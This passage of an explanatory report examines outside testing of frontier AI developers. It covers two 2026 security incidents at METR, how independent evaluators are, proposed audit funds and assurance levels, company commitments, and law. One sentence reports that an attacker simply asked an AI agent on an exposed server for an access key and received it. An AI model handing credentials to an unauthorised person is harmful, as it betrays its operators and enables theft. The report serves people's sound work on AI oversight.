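METR published an account of these measures on 17 February 2026. The following month, an attacker stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models. According to METR, a researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written with AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no natural limit on spending. METR was also so used to running large tests that it didn't recognise the extra activity as theft.

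In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database tool with a flaw that could have revealed unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only data from less sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly added some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or obtained any non-public data.

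METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models or information. In May, METR had left data outside the barrier that should have protected it, and it avoided a leak partly by luck. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. METR's findings about both incidents come from its own investigation with its security consultants.

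These failures were fairly ordinary, and shared security rules might help prevent them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose such rules in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British security think tank RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI companies, and compared six types of access against seven risks, such as stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders receive, supported the report.

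Hurel and colleagues recommend giving testers only the access they need, for a limited time, and specifying whether the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for each protection. They also want the two sides to agree on common access tiers. METR's March incident shows why both need to be involved. METR should have kept the key off a personal server, but it also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. A limit or an earlier expiry date could have stopped the theft sooner without reducing what METR could learn about the models.

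## How independent the testers are

A tester with good access may still have reasons to go easy on the company that grants it. The company may be paying for the work, the tester may hope to be invited to test the next model, or the tester's staff may have friends at the company. A tester can face one of these pressures without the others, so it helps to ask about each separately.

| Question | OpenAI's network red teamers | Paid specialists, such as SecureBio | METR | Government institutes, such as UK AISI |
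|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | OpenAI, for each project | Usually the developer | METR and the developer, by agreement | The institute and the developer, by agreement |
| Who pays? | OpenAI | The developer, for some projects | Donors, though developers provide free tokens | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI sets the first priorities, and experts can add to them | SecureBio chooses its methods, but the developer decides which versions to provide | It varies; OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face investigation | The institute chooses its tests, but the developer decides which versions to provide |
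| What ties might matter? | OpenAI asks for applicants without conflicts of interest | SecureBio discloses conflicts in its reports | Some staff have strong social ties to company employees | The government may want the company's investment or cooperation |
| Who can end the arrangement? | OpenAI, by not calling on them again | Either side | Either side | Either side |

OpenAI's network red teamers are formally the least independent testers. This matters less than it might, because their job is only to report problems and someone who works ten hours a year for OpenAI has little income to lose by being blunt. A bigger concern is that OpenAI can influence the findings by choosing whom to ask.

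Specialist organisations may depend more on repeat work. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment contingent on the results, according to its November 2025 account of its external testing. SecureBio asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses in each public report whether it received funding, and refuses projects whose funding depends on the findings. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but a developer that dislikes a report can still choose another assessor next time.

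UK AISI doesn't need developers' money, but it does need them to share their unreleased models. Ministers who want an AI company to invest in their country may also not welcome a hostile report about it. The institute is one of METR's funders, so the two aren't entirely separate. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

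### Donations and free tokens

METR's first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes that funding and parallel work on AI misuse by RAND, a research institute. Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

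METR takes no money from AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was once open to donations from individual employees of these companies, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the donations below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

METR accepts free tokens, which let it run the companies' models without paying. Barnes listed free access among the incentives that could conflict with METR's independence. For the autumn 2026 investigation of research speed at Anthropic, METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. The theft of METR's key in March 2026 showed that such tokens can be worth a lot of money.

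With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for many of its tokens. But donors can't buy it access to unreleased models, so it depends on the companies more for access than for money.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that an independent nonprofit, rather than the developers, choose and pay the assessors from a common fund that AI companies would pay into. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie consider comparable to the average audit fees of large American companies.

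They cite Enron as a warning. The energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Under their plan, an assessor that works with only one AI company would have to rotate after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund would largely solve the problem of a company choosing and paying its own examiner. It would help less with access, because a company could pay its share and still refuse to provide an early model. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should launch the fund and provide its initial money. The nonprofit running it would therefore need firm protection from its contributors.

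### The case against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In response, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

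SE Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with someone they were auditing, or if their managers had a similar history with the client's managers. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under that standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

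Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI and funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

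These links are a good reason for detailed disclosure, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic can influence METR through money. METR has many other donors, and the RAND grant would have been at least two steps removed from Anthropic's investors. The social ties seem more important, because people may be reluctant to embarrass their friends even if no money is involved.

SE Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, can't meaningfully monitor a company with thousands, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. That doubt may be too harsh, because METR lists 25 people as technical staff. But a small team has to trust more of what a company gives it. METR's 11-week investigation of research speed at Anthropic covered only one question at one company, and METR relied on one of OpenAI's own models to get through the evidence on the Hugging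 Face break-in.

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. SE Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The terms Anthropic announced a month later let METR publish its conclusions without a veto, but they don't meet this objection, because METR still can't require Anthropic to fix a problem.

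### What METR says it is doing

METR long ago disclaimed the auditing role that SE Gyges thinks it can't perform. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop the science of evaluations so that governments, other outside organisations or companies' own teams could use its methods.

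METR's ambitions have grown since then. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls the *Frontier Risk Report* the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. Making that claim invites closer scrutiny of METR's independence than only designing tests would. Its current policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

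A disclosure policy can't fully address the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. METR admitted that it set a high bar for challenging redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* partly because it needed good relations with the companies. An evaluator may also hold back without being asked or paid to, because it decides that a minor criticism isn't worth an argument.

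In METR's defence, its good relations with the companies gave it evidence that no other outsider had. Its case in the *Frontier Risk Report* would have been much weaker without their internal models and records. Deeper access to Anthropic later let METR tell the public that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR can't issue orders, but it can influence legislation by sharing what it learns with lawmakers. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in and wider patterns in agent incidents.

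SE Gyges is right that METR isn't comparable to a bank supervisor, and Amodei's analogy could give people a false sense of security. But an investigator without authority can still report accurately. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's arguments is some evidence that it does, though readers can't tell how many criticisms it chose to leave out.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an outside assessment deserves. They define an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor would need deep access to non-public information. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

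| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions on trust and assess the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
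| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's red-teaming network falls outside this scale because its members look for problems on OpenAI's behalf and don't verify the company's claims. A pre-release assessment like SecureBio's is closest to AAL-1. The *Frontier Risk Report* and METR's work inside Anthropic have some features of AAL-2, such as interviews, internal records and attention to how a company uses its models. But METR still had to take the companies' word on important points about training, so these projects probably belong between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Current methods are far from AAL-4, since a determined developer could mislead METR by withholding documents.

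To better protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public saw only a redacted version.

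Three of the paper's authors work at METR and others work at Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully. However, the paper's scale puts the best existing work at the lowest level, which isn't very flattering to these organisations.

Waiting periods could be hard to introduce. The field is small, and many people with the necessary skills have worked at AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that recruits from these companies may still own shares they can't sell for some time. A strict ban on such ties would make it harder to find qualified testers, at least until there are many more of them.

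### What companies have promised

Under Anthropic's published criteria, its outside evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition better than the operational one, because its team uses Anthropic's offices, computers and internal tools. Anthropic itself decides whether an evaluator meets the criteria.

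Besides METR and SecureBio, Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes Anthropic less dependent on METR's judgement. But Accenture also helps clients adopt AI, so it could have commercial conflicts of interest that a nonprofit like METR doesn't.

President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee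 oversee the whole system and make sure any problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump has since appointed officials to lead a task force on the subject, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

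The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they should also have formed an internal safety team and announced a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to convene the independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

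The auditors may therefore start before a company has set the standards they are supposed to check. It's also unclear whether a company could use METR to meet the commitment. METR's current funding rules would prevent this if "hire" means pay.

### What the law requires

American state laws require more disclosure about outside testing, but not the testing itself. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, large frontier developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law and is due to take effect in January 2027.

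Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked early enough but couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few qualified testers. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

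Several federal proposals appeared in the United States in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a blueprint from OpenAI that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. But by 30 September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. Without a federal law, a developer that dismissed its outside auditor would be breaking a public promise but would probably face no federal penalty.
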